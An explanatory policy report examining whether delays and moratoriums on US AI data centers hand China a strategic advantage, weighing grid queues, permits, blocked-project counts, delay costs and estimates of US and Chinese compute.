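# Does delaying AI data centers in the United States give China a strategic advantage?

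## The claim and the premises it needs

Companies create and run artificial intelligence (AI) in data centers, large buildings that are full of specialized chips and can use as much electricity as a town. By September 2026, more than 300 communities in 44 U.S. states had adopted data center bans or moratoriums (legal pauses on permits or construction), according to *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), a Roll Call article by former senators Saxby Chambliss and Kent Conrad. Opponents of these measures say that slower construction in the United States gives China the lead in AI.

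New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide data center pause on July 14, 2026. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, made that claim in a two-word post the same day: "China wins." Curtis (2026) quoted the post with approval in *John Fetterman Has Just Two Words for New York*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright attacked the pause on Fox News the next morning. According to the network's summary, *Energy secretary criticizes New York's data center ban amid AI race*, he argued that it would raise utility costs and put the United States behind China.

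The part about China is the network's paraphrase. Fox Business' *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings* quotes Wright only on electricity prices. Hochul had said the state's grid was already overtaxed, and Wright replied that she "has it exactly backwards" because data centers help bring prices down. The paraphrase does fit Wright's general position, though. In an earlier interview reported by NewsNation, Wright called it "critical" to lead China in AI.

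### From a power shortage to a fight over permits

The claim is older than most of the moratoriums. On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration released *America's AI Action Plan*, which introduced more than 90 federal policies, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025). The plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and contrasts American energy capacity, stagnant since the 1970s, with China's fast-growing grid. It calls for faster permits and a bigger American grid. That month, the AI company Anthropic made a similar case in *Build AI in America* (2025), which blamed slow federal, state and local approvals for years of delay but said the United States should not adopt China's approach to permitting.

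OpenAI named this worry the "Electron Gap" with China in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), published that September. Its chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), used the phrase in an October 27 letter to the White House science office. He wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, against 51 in the United States, and asked for a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year. OpenAI called electrons "the new oil" in its public version of the letter, *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025).

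In 2025 the warning was mostly about power plants, transmission lines and paperwork. Its focus shifted to outright bans in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data center construction nationwide until Congress passed safeguards on AI. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that a moratorium "simply means China is going to move quicker" (NOTUS, *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*). Fetterman called the idea "China First" (Fox News, *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal*, 2026).

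The sponsors anticipated the objection, and their bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the ban as a way to "stop a global race." *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that China would be among the countries cut off.

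New York put into effect a proposal that had little chance in Congress. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, told Long and Webb (2026), in *'I wouldn't call it panic'*, that it made "zero sense" to "hand AI over to China." Governor Hochul had resisted an outright moratorium as recently as May. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, reported that by October it was at the center of her reelection campaign.

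Members of both parties make the claim, and so do people with money at stake, including OpenAI, which needs the electricity. Michael Bellaman runs the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors, and about one in seven of its contractors has data center work. He warned of a "strategic advantage to our global competitors" in the Washington Examiner's *A data center moratorium would undermine America's future*. Others argue from free-market convictions, including the economist Vance Ginn in the Washington Examiner's *Build the cloud here, or China will there* (2026). These interests and convictions don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to spell out its steps.

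### What a data center contains and what it needs

An AI data center holds thousands of chips, wired together so they can work on one problem as a single machine, along with storage, networking and cooling equipment. The chips supply compute, the capacity needed to train and run AI systems. Anthropic divides construction into three kinds of project: the data center itself, the power plants that supply it, and the transmission lines that connect them. Each needs its own permits, and a finished building cannot run at full capacity until the power arrives.

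Companies use compute for training and inference. During training, developers feed an AI model vast amounts of data, from which it learns patterns. Inference is running the finished model for users, or for agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. A single use takes far less compute than training, but billions of uses add up. Anthropic noted in 2025 that many expected inference to need at least as much power as training.

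Training and inference also differ in where they can go. In 2025 developers trained the largest models mainly inside single data centers, and Anthropic expected one training run to need a 2-gigawatt site in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt site in 2028. Few places can supply that much power to one site. Inference works well in smaller, scattered centers, preferably near users, because distance adds delay to every response. A ban that stops one giant training site therefore does a different kind of damage from one that stops several small inference centers with the same total capacity.

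A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts. Hochul said that a 50-megawatt data center, the smallest that New York's pause covers, uses as much power as 50,000 homes. One gigawatt is twenty times as much power, or enough for a million homes at that rate.

A site's electricity use in gigawatts does not show how much computing it can do, so analysts also use the H100-equivalent, the rated performance of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Ten thousand newer chips, each rated at two and a half times the speed of an H100, count as 25,000 H100-equivalents. The unit lets analysts add up different chips, but it relies on rated speed and leaves out memory, networking and software, which can matter a good deal when comparing American and Chinese hardware.

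US export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. They do not affect China's power plants or its ability to construct buildings. Brookings, a Washington think tank, attributes Chinese AI developers' shortage of computing power to these controls and to limited capital.

This matters because the scarcest input, which economists call the binding constraint, limits what a country can build. Adding more of any other input doesn't help until that constraint eases. If OpenAI is right that the constraint is electricity in the United States, and Brookings is right that it is chips in China, a month of delay may not affect both countries equally.

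### The five premises

"China wins" is a conclusion. Getting to it from a pause on construction takes five premises, which advocates rarely state separately.

1. Delay reduces the compute under American control and does not merely move it.
2. China can use the interval to gain.
3. The ground lost is large compared with the American lead, and hard to recover.
4. A lead in compute brings strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get one's way against a rival by military, economic or political means.
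5. Building at full speed yields more capacity over time than building with local consent.

President Trump gave a reason to doubt premise 1 in a post attacking Hochul's decision, quoted by Reisman (2026) in *Trump knocks Hochul's data center moratorium*. Trump said that the companies "are now being sought in Alabama, Florida, Texas, Arizona" and elsewhere. If a developer whom New York turns away builds in Texas instead, New York loses the jobs and the taxes, while the country loses only the time the move takes. Where this displacement is complete, the country loses no compute that China could exploit.

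A national moratorium would prevent developers from avoiding delays by moving projects to another state. They might then build abroad, and it would matter who controls those data centers. An American company's data center in an allied country could still count as American compute for many purposes, though the foreign government would have some power over it.

Premise 2 covers two mechanisms. China could gain ground just by building at its usual pace while the United States slowed down, or the American pause could itself help Chinese companies, for instance by sending them customers. Donald Kimball of the Washington Policy Center describes the second in *A data center moratorium would be a gift to China*. He compares a late American offering to Microsoft's Windows Phone, a decent product that reached the market after developers had settled on other platforms.

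Either way, China needs chips, electricity and money to make use of the delay. If it cannot get enough chips, it gains little from the delay, however fast it builds power plants. The premise fails outright if China's compute would barely grow during the delay and its companies would gain no business from it.

Premise 3 is about size, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose the United States has four times as much compute as China, and China's doubles every year. China would need two years to reach the present American level, so the American lead can be stated as a ratio of four or as 24 months. A delay that left American compute 10% lower than it would have been would cut the ratio to 3.6 and the lead to about 22 months. A delay that left it 50% lower would cut the lead to 12 months. Both delays shrink the lead, but only the second seems large enough to change who is winning.

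Even if a delay set the United States back, it might return to its old path within a few years by resuming construction with more money and better chips. Those who doubt this usually believe that the present period is special. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead." If they are right, capacity that arrives late is worth much less than the same capacity on time.

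The standard text for premise 4 is the Action Plan's prediction, quoted in American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will set the standards the rest of the world follows and gain "broad economic and military benefits." Besides compute, an ecosystem includes the models, the companies that build on them and the people who use them. The Council on Foreign Relations holds that the United States and China, which lead in the most advanced models, will not necessarily become the largest economic beneficiaries of AI. Kimball, who opposes a moratorium, thinks wide adoption is arguably more important than top performance. If a country can have the most compute and still fail to turn it into wealth or military strength, losing some of that compute does it less harm than the slogans imply.

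Premise 5 does not mention China, and advocates almost never state it. They need it because a delay can only be measured against an alternative, and the usual alternative is a country that builds at full speed and meets no opposition. But people who feel a project was forced on them can sue, vote out the officials who approved it, and campaign to ban the next one. If that happens often enough, building fast eventually produces fewer data centers than building slowly, and the time spent winning consent is not a net loss.

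Some who want more data centers also worry about losing public support. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) advises policymakers and technology leaders to gain that support. *US Energy Secretary says 'there's nothing wrong' with data centre critics* (Combs, 2026) reports that, two weeks before the New York pause, Wright spoke to an industry audience about wanting to win opponents' "hearts and minds." Bellaman, whose article calls a national freeze "insanity," also wants builders to proceed by "consent, compensation, and collaboration." None of them accepts that a moratorium is the way to get consent. A pause might just as well harden opposition or spread elsewhere. A lobbyist told Long and Webb that the industry's real worry about New York was the precedent.

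The argument needs all five premises, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the whole argument would have about a 33 percent chance. They are not really independent, because a long national halt makes premises 1, 2 and 3 all more likely than a one-year pause in one state does. If a premise fails, so does the China argument against delay, but delay might still be a bad idea for other reasons, such as lost construction jobs.

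### A strong version and a weak one

People who make the claim often mean different things by it. The strong version, which is what "China wins" means if taken literally, is that any delay would make the United States lose the AI race, while the weak version is that long delays would weaken the country's strategic position. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) makes the weak claim when it writes that a federal moratorium "could hinder the US's global competitiveness."

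The strong version depends on a much more demanding form of premise 3. Even a short pause must set the United States back enough to change the outcome, which requires the race to have something like a finish line, a point after which the country behind can no longer catch up. The weak version requires only a delay long and widespread enough to leave the United States with noticeably less compute than it would otherwise have had, at a time when that compute matters. It also allows that a delay could be worthwhile despite the disadvantage.

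Many advocates switch between the strong and weak versions of the claim. Chambliss and Conrad call outright bans "an existential threat" to American competitiveness and national security, and then write in Roll Call that "a ban here does not stop AI from being built." The losses they list are construction jobs, tax revenue and local growth. Kimball says that a moratorium would hand China "a free win" but expects the American buildout to continue under one, more slowly and at greater expense. In both cases, the main claim is the strong version, but the reasoning supports at most the weak one.

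The length and scope of the delay also matter. Gottheimer objected to a "blanket moratorium," which the Sanders bill would impose with no fixed end. New York's pause lasts up to a year, applies in one state, and exempts projects that already have approval. A person could accept the weak version of the claim as an argument against the Sanders bill and still think it has little force against New York's pause.

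## What delays American data centers, and how much computing power is lost

When a town, a regulator or a utility stops a data center, the developer may build it later on the same site (postponement), give it up (cancellation) or build it somewhere else (displacement). The first premise of the China argument, that delay reduces the compute under American control, is fully true only of cancellation. With postponement or displacement, the country loses only the computing the data center would have done until it opens on the original site or elsewhere. Public debate usually combines all three outcomes in one dollar figure.

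Delays also overlap, because a developer can wait for a grid connection, a transformer and a permit at the same time. The site opens when the last one arrives. A one-year pause on permits adds a year to a project that has everything else ready, but it may add nothing to one whose grid connection is three years away, as long as the utility keeps working during the pause.

### Waiting for electricity

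Before a large customer connects to the grid, the utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load at peak demand, then builds any upgrades it thinks necessary. In *Flexible Data Centers*, Brancucci, Cutler and Jenkins (2025) estimate that the wait is three to seven years, while building the data center takes 18 to 24 months. Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, drawing mainly on the International Energy Agency, give a lower national estimate of one to three years, with three years for California and up to seven for Northern Virginia.

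Power plants wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that connecting a new source of power took five years on average in 2023, up from less than two years between 2000 and 2007. The wait has grown partly because solar and wind projects are smaller and more numerous than the plants for which grid operators designed the process. These waits affect a data center indirectly, when its utility has no spare power to sell, although people often quote them as if they were waits for data centers.

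Connection rules make a large difference to how long new power plants wait to join the grid. Most American grid operators require grid upgrades to be finished before a new power plant connects. Texas lets the plant connect first and orders it to cut output when lines overload. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that this gets projects connected in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere.

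Equipment shortages also cause delays. Large transformers, which convert electricity between the high voltage of long-distance lines and the lower voltage that customers use, took about a year to arrive before the pandemic. In North America they now take more than two years on average, and sometimes five. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that several major manufacturers have sold their main equipment lines three to four years ahead. The largest cloud companies are affected least because they order early and pay up front to reserve a place in line. If one of their projects is canceled, the manufacturer gives the slot to the next buyer, so the country still gets the transformer.

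Many developers avoid the grid queue by generating their own power on site, usually with gas turbines. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that an American data center takes about 18 months to start operating this way and 30 months with a grid connection. But turbines are now scarce. Large ones take two to three years or more to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. On-site gas also works better for sites of a few hundred megawatts than for the gigawatt sites companies are planning, so most operators use it as temporary power until they get a grid connection.

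### Permits and local refusals

Permits can delay even a rich company's data center. Knuhtsen and colleagues used state and federal filings to trace the case of Project Jupiter, a campus that Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are planning in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The campus was to run on two gas plants, and the applicant asked the state to cap each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions just below 250 tons a year, the level at which a plant counts as a major source of pollution. State regulators calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, they ordered a hearing and moved their decision from April to July.

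Oracle then withdrew the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline. New Mexico's land office had already refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029. If they are right, a well-funded project will open about two years late even without a moratorium.

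A local refusal can have less effect than a slow permit. Fortune (2026) reported that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later. Opponents have stopped other projects. According to the University of Florida, the developers QTS and Compass abandoned the Digital Gateway, a multibillion-dollar project in Prince William County, Virginia, after courts threw out the county's rezoning.

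Knuhtsen and colleagues say that many cancellations, including Compass's withdrawal, removed no capacity due in 2026 because the projects had no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. They say opponents often stop proposals that exist only on paper but rarely slow a financed project that is already under way. Project Jupiter is one of the exceptions.

### What the moratoriums cover

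New York has paused only some data center permits. Governor Hochul's Executive Order No. 62 stops the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing discretionary environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more. The order applies to new sites and expansions whose applications the state had not accepted as complete by July 14, MeriTalk SLG reported. It does not affect local permits, and it exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care, education or research.

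Hochul has described the pause as lasting about a year, but the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline and that the pause ends when the Department of Public Service finishes an environmental impact statement on the whole industry. The department must also hold a technical conference on grid connections by December 31, 2026, and publish a white paper by February 12, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

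On June 4, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would pause state permits for one year for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The bill would also create separate electricity and water rates for data centers and add labor protections, its sponsor said in the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. It had still not become law in early December, when *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that it was on its way to the governor.

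Before New York's pause, Maine's legislature passed LD 307, which would have been the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found less than 5 megawatts of planned data centers in Maine, so the country would have lost almost no compute from the ban. New York is a bigger market than Maine but still a minor one. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* contrasts it with Virginia, the largest market, which had 11,275 megawatts in operation.

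Local moratoriums vary more in length. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, lists moratoriums of six months in Harpersville, Alabama, one year in Superior, Wisconsin, and 18 months in Santa Fe County, New Mexico. Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centers through 2031, citing its limited water supply. Neither Harpersville nor Independence County had a proposed data center to stop. Similarly, Knuhtsen and colleagues found that four Indiana counties with moratoriums had no data centers and no projects beyond an early stage.

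The restriction in Texas may matter most. In the summer of 2026, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered a statewide pause on data center grid connections and an audit of projects. Texas has far more construction than New York, and it is one of the states where President Trump said developers leaving New York were in demand. If the pause lasts, displaced projects will have less access to the most obvious place to relocate.

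The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bills for a national halt, S.4214 and H.R.9442, have not become law. Both will lapse if they aren't enacted before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. In June, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the proposed halt was unlikely to take effect.

The November midterms have made a national moratorium somewhat more likely. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) describes ballot measures on data centers as a dominant feature of the election. The planning news site Planetizen, which published that article, also reported that some leading and incoming House Democrats were urging a national moratorium. Representative Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, was among those pressing for quick action. A moratorium is still far from becoming law, since it would need the Senate's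 approval and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### What the counts of blocked projects measure

Data Center Watch, the source of the most quoted figures, reports in *Q1 2026* that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year. For the second quarter, the group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, more than half of the large developments it began tracking in that period, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

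The $64 billion figure that has circulated for the third quarter comes from a different tracker, Relae, which counts only projects that community pushback stopped altogether. McLaren reports that Relae found 16 of them, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally denied seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five. Because Relae leaves out delays, its total can't be compared with the second-quarter figure to tell whether opposition rose or fell.

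Totals for canceled and delayed projects depend at least as much on how researchers count them as on what happened. Egan, writing for the market research company Industrial Info Resources, reported 112 canceled or delayed projects worth $58 billion among those due to start construction between January 2025 and December 2027. That is more projects, but less money, than in any of Data Center Watch's totals.

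| Count | Period | What it includes | Projects | Value | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Relae, via McLaren | Third quarter of 2026 | Canceled only | 16 | $64 billion | $4.0 billion |
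| Egan | Starts due 2025 to 2027 | Canceled or delayed | 112 | $58 billion | $0.5 billion |

"Blocked or delayed" is a reasonable measure of political conflict but a poor measure of lost compute, because it counts a $2 billion project that opens three months late the same as a $2 billion project that is never built. Adding quarterly totals together can also count a project twice, if opponents delay it in the winter and defeat it in the spring. Fortune reported just over 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, when Data Center Watch counted 75 disrupted projects, which suggests that most of the disruptions were delays.

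Many of the projects were also unlikely to open on time, or at all. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as speculative until it has at least two of land, a power source and permits, but a company can announce one with much less. Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt "Data City" with 300 megawatts to open in 2026, but satellite images show no construction. By April 2026, developers and other large users in Texas had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts to the state's grid, nearly five times its record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 gigawatts of that as phantom demand.

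Similar problems affect a widely repeated claim from Sightline Climate, a data company, that half of the capacity planned for 2026 will be late or canceled. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported Sightline's finding that up to 11 gigawatts due in 2026 worldwide showed no sign of construction. Sightline expected about 12 gigawatts in the United States in 2026 and found only 5 under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two biggest cloud companies alone have more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues' forecast of what such companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent over six months, and their forecast for rented data centers changed by less than 5 percent.

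SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and has a commercial reason to criticize rivals' forecasts, but it checks individual sites against filings and satellite images, and its case about 2026 is convincing. Its analysis is much weaker evidence about later years. A site that lost its rezoning in early 2026 would probably have opened in 2028 or later, so the forecast for 2026 would likely be steady whether or not local opposition is doing serious damage. The analysis also came out in June, before the pauses in New York and Texas.

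### What a year of delay costs a developer

Whether companies wait out a delay or move depends on how much waiting costs them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy built a financial model to estimate this cost for a new 100-megawatt data center in each of ten countries. The model assumes that a large cloud company owns the center, pays for it with its own cash and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips. It accounts for construction, equipment, electricity, staff, taxes and the time until the site opens. The company initially rents out each chip for $10 an hour, with 70 percent of capacity in use. It replaces the chips every four years, and after 12 years the site can be resold for eight times its average annual earnings.

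The model discounts future money at about 6 percent a year after inflation, and averages the results for a site with on-site gas power and one that waits for the grid. In the United States, the site is worth about $10 billion over its life, and opening a year late cuts that by $543 million. Doubling the price of electricity would cut it by $441 million, losing typical state tax breaks by $338 million, and a moderate tariff on servers by $172 million.

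Discounting alone would produce a figure close to the $543 million. Moving a $10 billion stream of profits back by one year, at a 6 percent discount rate, reduces its present value by about $570 million. The model thus treats a delay almost purely as postponement, with the company collecting the same money later. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also argue that the losses from a late start can compound, because a developer with less compute trains weaker models, wins fewer customers and has worse tools for building the next generation. Their estimate doesn't seem to include this effect, so if they are right about it, the true cost is higher, especially for a company among the leaders in AI.

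Small differences in building speed change the ranking. The United States ranks second of the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates. A year's delay would drop it to fifth, with Finland, Canada and India also ahead, while building nine months faster would put it first. China is not one of the ten, so the model can show American delay sending investment to the Gulf or Canada, but not whether any would go to China.

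In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (November 2026), Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues compare a grid connection with three ways of powering a data center off the grid: gas turbines and two kinds of solar farm with batteries. To compare them, they add the cost of each option to the value of the computing the owner misses while waiting, which they set at $2.40 per chip-hour, the market price for renting an H100. They then divide the total by the electricity the system delivers over its life to get a price per kilowatt-hour that includes the cost of delay.

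On energy cost alone, the grid is generally cheapest. When the cost of waiting is included, solar panels and batteries on a direct-current network, the fastest option at about two years to build, become the cheapest choice in 85 percent of the locations studied. That share falls to 55 percent if gas plants take three years instead of four. At the typical location, solar is cheaper than the grid as long as a chip-hour is worth at least $1.61.

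In both studies, time matters more than the price of electricity, but their estimates of what a year is worth differ. At $2.40 an hour each, 100,000 idle H100s forgo about $2.1 billion in rent a year. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that such a site needs 131 megawatts, so the loss is about $1.6 billion per 100 megawatts, three times the Carnegie figure. The gap is mostly because Newkirk and colleagues count the full rent of chips that could be working elsewhere, whereas in the Carnegie model a delay postpones both the company's payment for its chips and its income from them. The consultancy CRA (2025) estimated that a large cloud company would pay almost 25 percent more for energy to open a year earlier. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think it should be willing to pay at least double. These estimates are too far apart to settle exactly what a year is worth, but all of them give companies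 a strong reason to find a way around a delay.

The country's computing power depends more on the chips than on the rent. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that chips typically arrive at the end of construction. If a site falls behind, its owner can usually install them in another building or let another customer have them, so the country loses little computing power. It loses a lot only when there are more chips than powered buildings can hold.

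Newkirk and colleagues also show that American developers could avoid much of the grid queue if they pay more. Their solar option needs hundreds to thousands of acres per site. The researchers assume that developers can get this land without difficulty, but a company that builds a large solar farm to avoid the queue may face a zoning fight. Some of the direct-current equipment is also not yet on the market.

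### Where blocked projects go

Developers prepare for refusals by keeping land in several places and often seeking permits for several sites at once. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, companies that expect to lose a vote increasingly withdraw their proposals beforehand, so that opponents elsewhere have no public rejection to cite. They then file a new design, look for an old industrial site or move to a friendlier county. A tracker may therefore record a cancellation while the project continues under another name. The five withdrawals in Relae's third-quarter count are the entries most likely to be such cases.

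No one publishes a count of blocked projects that move to another site, so nobody knows what share reappears or how much later. Moving seems to be getting harder. Data Center Watch has identified 843 opposition groups, with at least one in every state except Hawaii. Places with no proposals are passing bans, and Texas has its own pause.

Building abroad takes longer in most countries. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate 24 months from approval to first operation in the parts of the United States that welcome data centers, compared with 34 months in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Their estimate for the United Arab Emirates is about 22 months, but it excludes the effects of the war with Iran. An Iranian drone has already hit an Amazon data center in the region, and the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after the fighting began, to $5 million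 for $100 million of coverage. In the model, a prolonged war would put the Emirates in sixth place.

At a conference in Macau in September, one speaker said that demand for data centers in Asia also far exceeded supply, and John Taylor of the architecture firm Gensler spoke of "a lot of pushback" in many parts of the world (Fortune, 2026).

Compute abroad is also worth less to Washington than compute at home, because a host government can tax a data center, require local partners and decide where its data may go. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy add that a country hosting even a few percent of the world's compute could do real harm by credibly threatening to switch off its share. An American company's site in Canada is probably close to a full substitute for one at home, but a site in the Gulf is less so, especially for military work.

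### From blocked dollars to lost chips

A rough calculation shows how much the loss depends on displacement. It starts with the largest quarterly total, the $130 billion that Data Center Watch counted in early 2026, and the initial assumption that every project was real and none will ever be built.

The first step is to convert dollars into gigawatts, but published costs differ widely. CRA estimates about $12 billion per gigawatt, while Accenture's *The new playbook to energize AI data center development* (2026) gives $34 billion to $55 billion. CRA's figure probably excludes chips and other computing equipment, which make up 70 to 80 percent of the cost of an AI data center. Including them would raise the cost of a $12 billion building to between $40 billion and $60 billion.

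Announced project values seem closer to the price of the building. CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* reports that 25 cancellations in 2025 removed at least 4.7 gigawatts, an average of 188 megawatts each. Seventy-five projects of that size would total about 14 gigawatts, which implies only $9 billion per gigawatt. The calculation therefore uses CRA's $12 billion per gigawatt. This choice also favors those who warn about China, because it makes the estimated loss larger.

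At that price, $130 billion buys 10.8 gigawatts. By Newkirk and colleagues' figure of 131 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, one gigawatt runs about 763,000 H100s, so the blocked projects would have held about 8.3 million H100-equivalents. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which would raise that number without changing the proportions below. The lost 10.8 gigawatts would be close to the 12 gigawatts Sightline expected the whole country to add in 2026.

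Suppose developers rebuild 80 percent of the capacity one year late: 50 percent in other states, 15 percent in allied countries and 15 percent in the Gulf. These shares are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Compute missing | Nothing rebuilt | 80 percent rebuilt a year late |
|---|---|---|
| During the first year | 10.8 GW (8.3 million H100-equivalents) | 10.8 GW (8.3 million) |
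| Afterward, counting American-run sites anywhere | 10.8 GW (8.3 million) | 2.2 GW (1.7 million) |
| Afterward, counting only sites in the United States | 10.8 GW (8.3 million) | 5.4 GW (4.1 million) |

Displacement does not reduce the loss in the first year, when the full 10.8 gigawatts are missing. After that, it removes four-fifths of the loss, or half if only computing power in the United States counts.

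These figures are probably still too high. If the announced values do include chips, the starting loss falls to 2.4 gigawatts at Accenture's upper cost per gigawatt. Most of the 75 projects were also apparently delayed rather than canceled. If 20 average-sized projects were canceled, the canceled capacity was about 2.9 gigawatts at CRA's price per gigawatt, without subtracting any that moved elsewhere.

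New York's share is even smaller. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted investment at $10 billion, enough for about 0.8 gigawatts at the same price. The state's grid queue held nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests in May, according to the law firm Linklaters, but a place in the queue commits a developer to much less than an investment does. Most of the 0.8 gigawatts could go to other states, so premise 1 is weak for this kind of pause.

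The argument that delays give China an advantage is much stronger for a national moratorium. In the example, a national moratorium would also stop the half of the capacity that moved to other states. Unless more of that capacity went abroad, the lasting loss would rise from 2.2 gigawatts to 7.6 gigawatts, or about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. It would keep growing with every further quarter in which developers could not start projects.

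## How much AI computing power the United States and China have

Premise 2 is that China can use an American delay to gain ground. Whether it can depends on how much compute it has now and how quickly it can get more. Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5 percent to about 14 percent, mostly because they count different things.

### Located, owned, rented or working

If the American company Oracle owns chips in Malaysia and rents them to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, those chips are Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. They provide no computing power until they are installed.

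Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. This is the best estimate by location. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI hardware through customs records, company accounts and satellite images.

China's share is about half as large when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. The estimate covers chips that the American companies Nvidia and AMD and China's Huawei sold to customers in mainland China. It excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at roughly another 3 percent of the world total, and chips from smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon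 and Alibaba's T-Head. Those smaller makers' chips add about 1 percent, based on figures in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Including both groups brings China's share to about 9 percent. Rounding and the later cutoff date could explain the remaining difference from 10 percent.

ChinaTalk also tried to count the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Including those chips, it estimates that the companies can use 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute, with a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 1.8 million and 4.8 million.

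| Where the compute comes from | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |

The compute inside China comes to 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the 20 million that ChinaTalk uses as the world total. Including rented compute raises China's share to 14 percent. A companion article estimated the compute that Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and reached nearly the same total. But ChinaTalk is confident only that its number is within a factor of ten of the truth.

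Rented compute is the least certain part of China's computing power, and perhaps the most important for the future. US export controls generally allow Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips in other countries, even chips they could not legally import. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports a forecast that this rented compute will grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That increase would be twice Huawei's total output in 2026.

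This gives China a way to gain from an American pause without making more chips. If Nvidia had more chips than American data centers could power, some might go to data centers in Southeast Asia that rent to Chinese customers. No one has estimated how many would. The US government could also prevent this by restricting remote access, or at least monitor it by requiring cloud companies to report who their customers are, as ChinaTalk recommends.

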